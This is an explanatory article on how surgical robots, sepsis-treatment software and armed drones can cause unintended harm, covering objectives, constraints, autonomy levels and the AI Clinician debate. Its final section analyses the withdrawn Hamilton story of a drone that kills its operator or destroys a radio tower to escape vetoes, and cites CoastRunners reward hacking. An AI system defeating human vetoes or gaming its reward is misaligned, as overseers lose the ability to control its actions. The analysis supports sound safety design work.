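# Preventing harmful actions by medical and military robots

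## What medical and military robots do, and how they can cause harm

Medical robots act on a patient's body by holding surgical instruments, milling bone, aiming radiation or supporting a weak leg. Military robots work for armed forces on land, at sea and in the air, and some of them carry weapons. In both kinds, sensors collect data about the surroundings, software called the controller chooses an action, and motors carry it out. Unlike a warehouse robot, a surgical robot or an armed drone injures bodies as part of its ordinary work. Its designers therefore can't make it safe simply by forbidding all harm, and have to distinguish the harm that is part of its job from any other harm.

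A medical or military robot can cause the wrong kind of harm in four ways. It may pursue a badly stated goal, misidentify what is in front of it, carry out a harmful order from the person in charge, or be taken over by an intruder. Some of these harms have happened, some have appeared only in laboratories and simulations, and a few are still thought experiments, which deserve much less weight than accident reports.

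### One control cycle in the operating room

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a surgical controller in unusual detail. Two robot arms removed the appendix from live, anaesthetised rabbits. One arm held a grasper, and the other held an instrument that cuts with electric current.

The cycle starts from an objective, the quantity a controller is built or trained to increase or reduce. The team recorded 849 demonstrations with ordinary hand-held instruments on four live rabbits and trained the controller to reproduce the recorded movements. The objective was therefore, in effect, similarity to a surgeon's movements, and it did not include the rabbit's health.

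The controller received the picture from a camera inside the abdomen, plus the rotation, tilt and insertion depth of each instrument. It computed 16 small movements ahead, carried out three, and planned again from fresh data, at five steps a second.

The controller's choices had to pass several checks before they could affect tissue. The current could flow only if the controller's signal passed a threshold, the request came twice in a row, the cutting jaw was closed, the system was armed, and the operator's interlock allowed it. Before the motors moved, other software stopped any arm that came too close to the limits of its joints, or whose instrument strayed more than 5 mm from the point where it entered the body.

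The surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to set the current phase of the operation, and could take back control at any moment.

The robot completed the operation in three of four rabbits. In the fourth, the joint-limit check halted an arm at the hand-over, before any command from the controller had reached tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. A robot's safe state is the condition it is designed to enter when something fails, and here stopping was a good one. Under the controller, the instruments stayed within 0.84 mm of the entry point. Every excursion beyond 5 mm that day happened while a person was steering. All the rabbits survived the week of observation, but these results come from only four animals on a single day.

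### The same cycle in an armed drone

Armed forces publish much less about their robots' controllers, so this example is generic. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and crashes into it. Its objective might be to hit as many vehicles of a certain type as possible. It uses a camera, satellite positioning and perhaps a radar receiver. The controller compares the sensor data with a stored description of the target, picks the best match and plots a course.

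Before attacking, the weapon might check whether the target is inside the permitted area and whether the match is good enough. Some researchers have proposed adding an ethical governor, a separate module that tests each proposed attack against coded rules and can block it. The weapon attacks by diving at the target, which nobody can undo. A person activates the weapon and sets where and for how long it may search for targets, but may or may not have to approve the strike. If no approval is required, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explained in November 2026.

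A safe state is much harder to choose for a drone than for a surgical robot. If a surgical robot stops, the surgeon beside the patient can pick up the instruments. A drone that stops in flight will fall on whatever is below, and its operator may be many kilometres away, on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

### Objectives and constraints

A constraint is a condition every action must meet, however much breaking it would serve the objective. Suppose a hospital cart delivers medicines, and its objective is to reduce delivery time. The designers also want it never to hit anyone. They could add a penalty to the objective that counts each collision as ten minutes of delay, but the controller would then accept a collision whenever it saved more than ten minutes. If they made avoiding collisions a constraint instead, the controller would reject every route that passes within half a metre of a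 person, however much time it saved, and take the fastest of the remaining routes.

The difference shows up in real data. Before touching a live animal, Yee and colleagues compared 31 controller designs in a simulator and counted how often an instrument was forced more than 10 mm off its entry point. As they let training adjust more of the network that processes the camera image, the controller's error in copying surgeons fell from 0.152 to 0.142. Over the same series, the share of trials with a violation rose from 6% to 69%. By the measure it was trained on, the controller was improving, and it was becoming far more dangerous. (Each figure rests on 16 simulated trials, so the trend matters more than the exact percentages.)

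Constraints alone are not enough either, because a controller that does nothing never violates them. The team therefore chose the design that most often completed the approach to the appendix without a violation, which it did in 81% of trials.

### The rules the constraints come from

In war, the most important constraints come from international humanitarian law, which already applies to autonomous weapons.

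- **Distinction:** attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** an attack is forbidden if the civilian harm expected from it is excessive against the expected military advantage.
- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan or carry out an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.
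- **Protection of those out of the fight:** nobody may attack a fighter who has surrendered, or whom wounds or sickness have disabled.

Here, "noncombatant" means anyone who must not be attacked: a civilian taking no direct part in hostilities, a medic, or a fighter who has surrendered or is disabled.

In medicine, non-maleficence is the duty not to harm a patient, which in practice means not imposing an injury or risk that the expected benefit doesn't justify. Consent means that a patient who is able to decide must understand and agree to a treatment before receiving it, and may refuse one that would help.

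Some of these rules are easy to write as constraints but hard to apply. A rule against firing on someone who is surrendering takes one line of code, but it works only if a camera can recognise surrender. Proportionality is harder to write as a constraint because it requires a forecast of civilian harm and a judgement about how much is excessive, for which the law sets no numerical threshold. The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make such complex assessments, Anews reported.

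### Where each route to harm enters

A robot with a badly stated objective can carry out every later step perfectly and still produce the wrong result. The standard medical example is a thought experiment about a robot that injures a healthy patient to "cure" a disease it has only predicted.

Robots can misidentify what they sense. In the rabbit experiments, software was supposed to recognise the phase of the operation from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of control steps, so the surgeon supplied the phase by hand. In an earlier simulation, relying on such software reduced successful approaches from 81% to 25%. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

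A robot can cause harm even when its sensors and controller work as designed, because a person can give it a harmful order. For example, a surgeon might direct a robot to the wrong kidney, or a commander might send a drone to attack a clinic. A robot that could refuse such orders would help, but a mistaken refusal in the middle of an operation can also injure someone.

An attacker can corrupt a robot's sensing by spoofing, which means feeding it false signals that it accepts as real, such as false satellite positions. Attackers can also seize the command link or alter the controller. Ordinary testing may miss all of these vulnerabilities because the robot works normally until someone attacks it.

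A safeguard against one of these routes to harm can be useless against another, so it helps to keep them separate. Human approval may catch a bad goal or a misidentified target, but it offers little protection when the person approving gave the harmful order. A rule against attacking ambulances fails if the software labels an ambulance as a truck. None of the five conditions on the rabbit robot's electric current tested what tissue lay between the jaws, which was left to the surgeon watching the screen.

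### How much the robot does by itself

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy, which surgical researchers still use.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's movements | Remotely steered surgical arm |
| 1, robot assistance | The person has continuous control; the robot guides or assists | Software boundaries that keep an instrument in a safe region |
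| 2, task autonomy | The person starts a specific task and monitors it; the robot performs it | Stitching along a line the surgeon has marked |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the person selects or approves one | Powered artificial leg that adjusts to the wearer's intended movement |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon |
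| 5, full autonomy | No person needed | Science fiction, in the authors' view in 2017 |

The usual terms for weapons describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves attacks or watches the weapon to intervene after activation. These terms often describe a mission more than a machine, since the same loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and software-executed attacks, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues note.

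Neither scale measures danger. A Level 2 robot working near an artery may be riskier than a Level 3 robot harvesting hair follicles.

### Surgery in late 2026

Surgeons still control operations in hospitals. On the widely used da Vinci system, the surgeon steers the camera and instruments from a console and remains responsible for the procedure (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*).

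*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) provides the best count. It lists 49 surgical robots in the clearance records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2015 to 2023, with 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Its scale starts at 1, so Level 1 includes surgeon-steered machines that Yang and colleagues would put at Level 0. Only 19 of the 49 robots had accompanying clinical test data.

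The labels are also inconsistent at the top of the scale. One of the three Level 3 machines mills bone for knee and hip implants while the surgeon watches. The review *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at Level 4, together with laser eye surgery, where the laser runs a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters. Whatever the label, in both procedures a surgeon settles the plan and a machine then cuts living tissue without a hand on the tool. Autonomous cutting has therefore reached patients, in narrow procedures with a plan fixed beforehand. Soft organs pose a different problem because they shift and bleed.

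The best-known attempt at autonomous surgery on soft tissue is SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, from Johns Hopkins University and its partners. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, report success on all eight pig gallbladders they tested, without a surgeon's intervention. The organs were dead tissue outside the body. The team concentrated on the clipping and cutting steps, according to the project page, though accounts of the work often describe it as gallbladder removal.

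The system has two layers. The first is a planner that uses recent camera images to issue an instruction in ordinary language, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second turns the instruction into movement. The team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 other gallbladders. In some demonstrations, a person deliberately made the robot make a mistake, such as missing a grasp, and then showed it how to recover.

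This practice at recovery matters because even small error rates compound over many steps. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete 17 steps in a row, as SRT-H had to, only about 84% of the time. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, SRT-H's planner ran every three seconds and chose the right next step 97% of the time, but the right correction only 70%. People loaded the clips and swapped the tools. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer.

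Eight successes in eight operations are limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed in 31% of operations would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in twenty. The operations were also on dead tissue, which doesn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. The rabbit experiments a year later used living tissue, but the surgeon chose each phase, whereas SRT-H's planner had chosen the phases itself.

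### Weapons in late 2026

Weapons that select and attack targets after activation already exist, and the simpler ones are decades old. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals, dates from the late 1980s. The US defines a lethal autonomous weapon as any system that can identify, select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Critics object that this definition might include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote operator makes every decision about using force.

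The software that picks the target has changed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use public data from 2019 to 2024 to list 26 military systems with publicly documented unmanned or AI capabilities, and mark 14 of them as deployed. One is Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition in wide use in Ukraine that reportedly includes autonomous targeting. "Deployed" means only that armed forces have the system in the field, and some systems on the list only advise commanders. The label doesn't show how many strikes went ahead without a person's approval.

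The number of attacks carried out without a person approving the target isn't public. Available information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks, Anews noted in a report on treaty talks. Footage of a strike can show what a weapon hit, but it rarely shows whether somebody approved the target first. A manufacturer's claim of autonomy shows only what the weapon is supposed to be able to do. The public evidence doesn't support confident statements that such attacks are now routine or that they never happen.

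## How a goal of curing disease can lead a robot to harm the patient

Suppose a hospital gives a surgical robot the objective of reducing disease among its patients. The robot's controller can use a predictor, a program that estimates from medical records how likely each person is to fall ill. The predictor gives one healthy man a 5% chance of developing a serious disease. Removing the organ where the disease would start would reduce that chance to zero, so the robot operates. The man dies of a complication, though he would probably never have had any symptoms of the disease.

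In this thought experiment, the patient dies even if the robot predicts accurately and cuts flawlessly, because its objective of curing the disease didn't include keeping him alive.

An early version of the story involves a drug instead of a robot. Robert Wiblin told it by 2017 in a profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. A pharmaceutical company uses machine learning to invent and test new compounds. As the algorithms improve, human ideas mostly make the results worse, so the company lets the system run more and more of the experiments. Eventually the company gives it the goal of "reducing the incidence of cancer". The system designs a compound that prevents cancer in early tests, so that enough people will take it, and over several years people everywhere do. But the molecule also contains a timer, and years later it releases a poison that kills everyone with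 traces of the molecule in their body before they are old enough to develop cancer.

Wiblin added that the worry was about similar unintended consequences, not this particular drug. The drug scenario also requires a far more capable machine than the surgical one. The system has to foresee how a medicine spreads through the world and design a poison that no test detects for years, while the surgical robot needs only a predictor, a blade and permission to use it. Both systems measure success in the same way.

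### Why a count of cases treats a death as a success

The incidence of a disease is the number of new cases in a given period. A dead person can't become a new case, so killing someone at 50 lowers the future count as much as removing their risk of the disease at that age. Counting the people who are ill at a given moment would be worse, because the death of a sick patient would also lower that count.

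Suppose 5% of a group of 1,000 people will get a disease that kills 30% of those who have it. Surgery always prevents the disease but kills 2% of the people who undergo it.

| | Operate on nobody | Operate on everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of the disease | 50 | 0 |
| Deaths from the disease | 15 | 0 |
| Deaths from surgery | 0 | 20 |
| All deaths | 15 | 20 |

A controller that aims only to minimise the number of cases of a disease will operate on every patient, since 0 cases is better than 50. It would do the same if the surgery killed every patient, because the number of cases would still be 0.

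Counting deaths from the disease instead of cases doesn't fix the objective. Surgery for everyone still scores best, because it cuts those deaths from 15 to 0. Only the bottom row shows that the policy kills five more people than it saves. About 19 of the 20 people who die in surgery would never have had the disease, since that is true of 95% of the group.

### The treatment threshold

Human doctors also treat people based on a probability of disease, and they also harm some who turn out to be healthy. Pauker and Kassirer gave medicine its standard answer to how sure a doctor should be before treating, called the treatment threshold. This is the probability of disease above which treatment should, on average, do more good than harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation.

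There are four possible outcomes, and each gets a utility, a number for how good it is:

- U1: the patient has the disease and gets the treatment.
- U2: the patient is healthy and gets the treatment anyway.
- U3: the patient has the disease and gets no treatment.
- U4: the patient is healthy and gets no treatment.

If p is the probability of disease, treatment is the better choice when

p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2 > p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4.

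Now let B stand for the net benefit of treating a sick person, U1 − U3, and H for the net harm of treating a healthy one, U4 − U2. The inequality becomes p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

A doctor has to be surer that a patient is sick when the treatment is more dangerous for a healthy person, and can be less sure when it helps a sick person more.

In the surgical example, utility can be the chance of survival. A healthy person is certain to survive without surgery and has a 98% chance of surviving with it, so H is 0.02. A person who will get the disease has a 70% chance of surviving without surgery and a 98% chance with it, so B is 0.28. The threshold is 0.02 / 0.30, or about 6.7%. Everyone's risk is 5%, so the right decision is to operate on nobody, which agrees with the table.

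Under the case-counting objective, operating on a healthy person doesn't change the number of cases, so H is zero and the same formula gives a threshold of 0 / (0 + B), which is also zero. Any chance of disease, however small, then justifies surgery. A predictor that works from medical records will rarely put someone's risk at exactly zero, so in practice a robot with this objective would operate on almost everyone.

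The correct threshold also depends on which event the predictor forecasts. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic formula fails when the "disease" is itself the event that treatment is meant to prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot, because it then counts the same harm twice. Suppose the predictor in the example forecast death from the disease instead of the disease itself. Its number would already include the 30% death rate, so the correct threshold would be 2%. A designer who compared a 4% forecast of death with the 6.7% threshold would deny surgery to someone it would probably help.

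### When the predictor overstates the risk

A robot with the right objective can still do harm if it acts on a wrong probability. Suppose the controller now counts all deaths and uses the 6.7% threshold, but the predictor puts everyone's risk at 10% when it is really 5%. The controller calculates that without surgery 100 people will fall ill and 30 of them will die, while surgery will kill 20. Surgery would then save ten lives, so the robot operates on everybody. In reality only 15 people would have died without surgery, so operating on everybody causes five more deaths.

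Even a smaller error could reverse the decision. The true risk is 5% and the threshold is 6.7%, so a predictor that overstates risk by just over a third would reverse it for all 1,000 people. The hospital would not easily notice the error, because nobody has the disease after the operations, just as the controller forecast, and no record shows who would have stayed healthy without surgery.

### Why a favourable sum doesn't replace consent

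In the next case, suppose the predictor is right and the risk really is 10%. Operating on everybody lowers deaths from 30 to 20, which meets the threshold for operating. Should the robot operate on people who haven't agreed?

Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing robots that do no harm* that a healthcare robot has to follow the principle of non-maleficence, which differs from maximising expected benefit. Under the principle, nobody may harm one person to protect the interests of many others, and directly causing harm is worse than allowing it. Of the 20 people who die in surgery in this example, about 18 would never have had the disease, so a robot that operated without asking would have killed them to achieve a better overall outcome.

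If everyone's risk is the same, though, surgery lowers each person's chance of dying from 3% to 2%. Nobody is picked in advance to be sacrificed, and each of the 1,000 could sensibly choose the operation for their own sake. This is why preventive surgery can be good medicine and is reasonable to offer, but it doesn't give the robot the right to decide for them.

The sum also leaves out how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against the harms of the disease, which only the patient can supply. A death in surgery comes this week, while a death from the disease might come in twenty years. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for this weighting to the threshold. If a patient considers a death in surgery twice as bad as a death from the disease, the threshold doubles to 13.3%, and that patient is right to refuse at a risk of 10%. If the patient considers it half as bad, the threshold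 drops to 3.3%. Two people with identical records can reasonably make opposite choices, and a more accurate predictor would not help a controller tell them apart.

### The AI Clinician

The nearest real case is the AI Clinician, software that recommends doses but has no arm or pump to give them. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* as a way to improve decisions in intensive care. But it learned its recommendations from an objective, as a robot's controller might.

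In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs and often makes blood pressure fall dangerously. Doctors treat this with fluids through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise the pressure by narrowing blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give, and when.

The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. They built the program from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 more from a second American database. The program divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 patient states, using measurements such as heart rate and laboratory results. It grouped treatments into 25 combinations, each pairing one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. From the records, it estimated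 how often each combination, in each state, led to each other state. It then calculated which combination had the highest expected reward, with +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

This objective is far better than a count of sepsis cases because its sum includes H. A patient who dies from the treatment scores −100, the same as one who dies from the infection.

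The team reported that, on a scale from −100 to +100, the system's recommendations scored 84.5 on the second database, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. That database had no 90-day figures, so the team used deaths in hospital. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses that the system would have recommended. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced the findings to the public.

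However, no patient had been treated on the system's advice. The 84.5 was an estimate from the records of patients whose doctors had chosen treatments without it. Such estimates give most weight to patients whose doctors did roughly what the system would have done, and almost none to the others. The critics focused on this weighting.

#### The evidence behind the score

The weighting discards most of the data. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports that an evaluation of a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients effectively relied on a few dozen of them. Patients with long illnesses are the most likely to be discarded, because each further treatment decision is another chance for the doctor and the system to differ. Komorowski and two others who developed the AI Clinician also co-wrote the guidelines.

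Gottesman and colleagues also warn about confounding, which arises when something outside the data affects both the treatment and the outcome. Very sick patients may get fluids earlier than others and still die more often. If the data don't record how sick they were, a program may rate early fluids as harmful. Confounding may also explain the AI Clinician's finding about matching doses, since the patients who got far more than the recommended dose may have been the sickest.

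Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed in one of the original charts that a policy of giving no drugs to anybody scored higher than the doctors in most of the original team's 500 trial models. Taken literally, this result means that patients with sepsis would do better if nobody treated their blood pressure.

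Both sides agree that this happened because a no-drug policy matches only patients who received no drugs, and they were the healthiest. They disagree about whether the same flaw affects the AI Clinician's own score. Jeter and colleagues argue that it does, because a system can avoid being scored on hard cases by differing from the doctors, while the doctors' score includes every patient who died. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply that a system strongly biased towards healthy patients would mostly recommend no drugs. Their system recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them.

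The reply shows that the AI Clinician didn't learn to do nothing, but that doesn't make the 84.5 figure trustworthy. The method that produced the figure had also ranked a plainly bad policy above the doctors, and only a trial on patients could show how far off the figure was.

#### A patient with low blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues then built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. They plotted its recommendations for one patient. For much of a fifteen-hour period, the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target and the program recommended no treatment.

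This is the most alarming evidence in the dispute and also the weakest. The original team pointed out that it came from a different model, a much smaller group of patients and a single hand-picked case, in which the human doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours. It is evidence of what this kind of training can produce, but doesn't show what the AI Clinician would have done.

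The complaint about the four-hour blocks is stronger. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give vasopressors, and the pressure can recover. The block's summary may then show normal pressure together with a vasopressor, and a program could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

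#### Survival or blood pressure

The two teams also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include short-term goals such as healthy blood pressure, so that the program could learn what the drugs do. Komorowski and colleagues had deliberately chosen survival because blood pressure is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. They cite trials in which treatments that improved such readings left patients no better off, or worse. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a program rewarded only for hitting blood-pressure targets may overdose patients on vasopressors.

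Survival is the right goal, but it is known only once per patient, long after most of the decisions that affected it. Blood pressure gives feedback within minutes, but it is only a proxy for survival. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) compared the two goals and found that the short-term one produced recommendations closer to what doctors do. That might mean the recommendations were safer, or only that doctors pursue the same proxy.

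#### What later work has found

Later research has mostly confirmed that the difficulty is in the data. The 2021 study found that when a program lumps dissimilar patients into one state, it tends to recommend doing nothing. This is probably because the sicker patients in such a group get more drugs and die more often, so the drugs look harmful. Sorting patients by the features most closely tied to treatment and outcome reduced the problem. The study's program also gave doctors a range of acceptable doses instead of a single dose.

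*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a different danger, which a critic had raised in 2019. The usual treatments score badly among the sickest patients because many of these patients die regardless of treatment. If a rare treatment was given to only a handful of them, and they happened to live, a program that picks the treatment with the highest average score will pick the rare one.

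The AI Clinician's designers guarded against this by restricting the system to doses that doctors used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, but in the other 237, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had.

Newer methods are still scored using the same kind of estimate from old records, so reliable comparisons "remain elusive", according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which presents a tool for showing the AI Clinician's recommendations to doctors. A review from May 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, reaches much the same conclusion as the critics of 2019. Learned policies assume that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors, which is rarely true. Most of their output therefore provides hypotheses that need testing on current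 patients, with safety among the outcomes, before anyone uses them to guide treatment. Research also still treats the software as an adviser to the people who decide, as in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026).

The AI Clinician's designers never claimed otherwise. In their 2019 reply they called it "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

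### "But why would you?"

The cancer drug example, like the military story of a drone that attacks its own operator, is easy to dismiss. In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, Jeff Kaufman (2017) quoted it alongside a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips and another that buries it in handwritten notes, and complained that all such examples "seem kind of silly". A critic can ask why anyone would build such a system, or why they wouldn't just add the missing rule, which in the cancer example is that people should stay alive. Kaufman wanted a better example and wasn't arguing that advanced AI is safe. He reported hearing that 80,000 Hours might replace the cancer example.

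This seems right as a criticism of the story. The drug scenario requires a foolish instruction, an extremely capable system and years of failed checks. The surgical robot is less far-fetched, but it also depends on a hospital letting a machine cut open healthy people on its own initiative.

Designers constantly choose goals they can measure, and these goals are seldom foolish. No sensor measures a patient's welfare, but a screen beside every intensive care bed shows blood pressure, so designers have a good reason to base a program's reward on it. The rabbit surgery robot of Yee and colleagues learned from how closely its movements matched a surgeon's, because the team could record movements. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a 2020 review, puts a meaningful reward first among the problems to solve before such systems can enter clinics.

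Doctors also make this mistake. Komorowski and colleagues note that doctors often give extra fluid to raise a patient's blood pressure and urine output, even when it may damage the organs later. Senior doctors, they add, have to remind junior ones that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best treatment. A controller trained to improve such numbers would make the mistake more consistently, and its training data would contain no objections from senior colleagues.

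Including deaths in the objective does not remove the risk of harm. The AI Clinician was rewarded for patient survival, but the estimates of whether a treatment helped patients survive could still be wrong.

Still, people sometimes conclude too much from the reply. It shows that imperfect objectives are normal in medicine, but not that they lead to catastrophe. In the AI Clinician's case, outsiders spotted the warning sign in a published chart before the software had treated anyone. For a poor proxy to kill a patient, a machine would have to act on its own score with nobody checking.

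### What would prevent it

One remedy is to score the patient's whole welfare, including survival, pain, disability and the side effects of treatment, not just the disease. This fixes the original error, since H is no longer zero and killing a patient can't count as progress. Any medical controller should start from such a score. But someone has to put numbers on welfare, and the controller can damage whatever they leave out without lowering its score. The AI Clinician's reward was the same for a patient who went home well and one who survived with ruined kidneys. A welfare score also doesn't protect against an inflated prediction, as the doubled risk showed.

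Consent differs because it can be a constraint that forbids the robot to begin without the patient's agreement. Hutler and colleagues reach a similar requirement from the doctor's obligations. They argue that a person may not hand a task to an autonomous robot without good reason to believe that the robot will respect the obligations that bind that person. For example, a surgeon who may not operate without permission can't avoid that rule by having a robot operate instead.

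Relying on consent has two weaknesses. First, patients decide based on the forecast, so someone who agrees to surgery because of a 10% risk that is really 5% hasn't consented to surgery for a 5% risk. Second, many of the patients whom fast automatic treatment would help most, including people with severe sepsis, are too ill to consent. A relative or doctor has to decide for them, and that person also needs a trustworthy estimate.

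The third remedy is to bar irreversible acts that rest on a prediction alone. Before cutting, the robot would need evidence from the patient's body, such as a scan or a tissue sample. Decision theory offers support for this. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added testing first as a third option alongside treating and not treating, and derived the range of probabilities in which testing is best. Suppose that in the original example a harmless test finds all 50 people who will get the disease and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If only those who test positive have surgery, 145 people have it and about three die, compared with 15 deaths if nobody has surgery and 20 if everybody does. The robot can choose this option only if its controller allows for testing as well as for operating or not operating.

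An absolute ban would go too far, though. Some people with a high inherited risk of cancer choose to have healthy tissue removed because of that risk alone, and they may be right to. So the ban makes most sense as a limit on what the controller may start by itself. The patient and surgeon could still decide on preventive surgery together.

A rule that covers only irreversible acts does not prevent harmful inaction. The program that Jeter and colleagues built took no irreversible action when it recommended no treatment for a patient with low blood pressure, yet hours of low pressure can destroy organs. Dose limits that set only a maximum also fail to prevent undertreatment. For a robot that manages a continuing treatment, the rule has to cover stopping and waiting as well. If the controller proposes to withhold a standard treatment while the patient's readings are dangerous, it should have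 to call a doctor.

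## How a military goal can turn a robot against the wrong people

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that attacked its own side. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* quotes him. In his account, the drone was supposed to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator approving or refusing each strike. In training, it earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator, whose refusals kept it from earning them. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's commands.

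Hamilton withdrew the story within days, saying that he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had run any such simulation, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Full Fact couldn't verify every simulation the Air Force or its partners might have run, but it found no evidence that the events took place.

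Hamilton still called the scenario a "plausible outcome". Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* argues that the denial misses his point, because a policy of keeping a human in the loop is of little use if the machine can remove the human from it. Whether that could happen depends on how the drone earns points and how it gets permission to fire.

### The drone's points

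Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three of them.

| What the drone does | Points without a penalty | Points with a 50-point penalty for harming the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator and destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Cuts the radio link and destroys all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

Without a penalty for killing the operator, a controller that maximises points will do so, because it then earns 100 points instead of 70. The death itself earns nothing, but it removes the obstacle to the last 30 points. Like the objective that leads a surgical robot to operate on healthy people for a predicted disease, this one leaves the harm out of the score.

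The penalty makes killing the operator score lower than obeying only while vetoes are rare. The drone loses 10 points for each veto, so if the operator vetoed six sites, it would score 40 points by obeying and 50 by killing the operator. A penalty above 100 would fix this, since the drone can earn at most 100 points from the ten sites. But no penalty for harming the operator affects the third row.

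The designers could add a penalty for damaging the tower, but the drone might then fly behind a hill where the signal doesn't reach, or strike before the operator has time to answer. Each patch deals with one act, and the drone can still earn the 30 points through any other act that defeats the veto. The designers have to think of every such act in advance, because the controller needs to find only one that they missed.

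If the drone also earns 10 points for each vetoed site, it scores 100 whether it obeys or cuts the link, so it has no reason to attack the tower. But it could also score 100 by proposing ten absurd targets and collecting ten vetoes, without destroying any missile sites.

### What a constraint changes

In Hamilton's story, silence counts as permission, since the drone keeps attacking after the operator is dead. If the weapon instead couldn't fire at a target until it received a valid approval for that target, the seven approved sites would still be worth 70 points, but killing the operator or cutting the link would add nothing. If the drone did either before the approvals arrived, it would score zero.

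No score can outweigh this constraint, and it works without naming the operator, the tower or the hill. It has to be built into software or hardware that the controller can't alter, such as an ethical governor or a lock on the weapon.

Requiring a "yes" for every strike doesn't remove every bad incentive. The controller could still gain by forging an approval, or by choosing camera angles that make a doubtful target look like a launcher. Enemies also jam radio links, and a drone that needs approval can't attack while its link is down. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to let weapons continue without contact, which makes silence count as permission again.

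The story also requires a controller that can attack its operator and has learned that doing so increases its reward. If the software lets it target only missile sites, the drone can't select a tower. A drone that learns by trial and error would need to train in a simulation containing an operator it could kill, or a tower whose loss stopped the vetoes. Developers who built a simulation only to teach it to hit missile sites would have no reason to include either.

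Programs have exploited badly designed scoring rules in simulations, though. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* compares Hamilton's story with a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The program earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored 20% more than human players. Nobody told the program to stop, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a program would resist an operator.

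### A controller that learns from a veto

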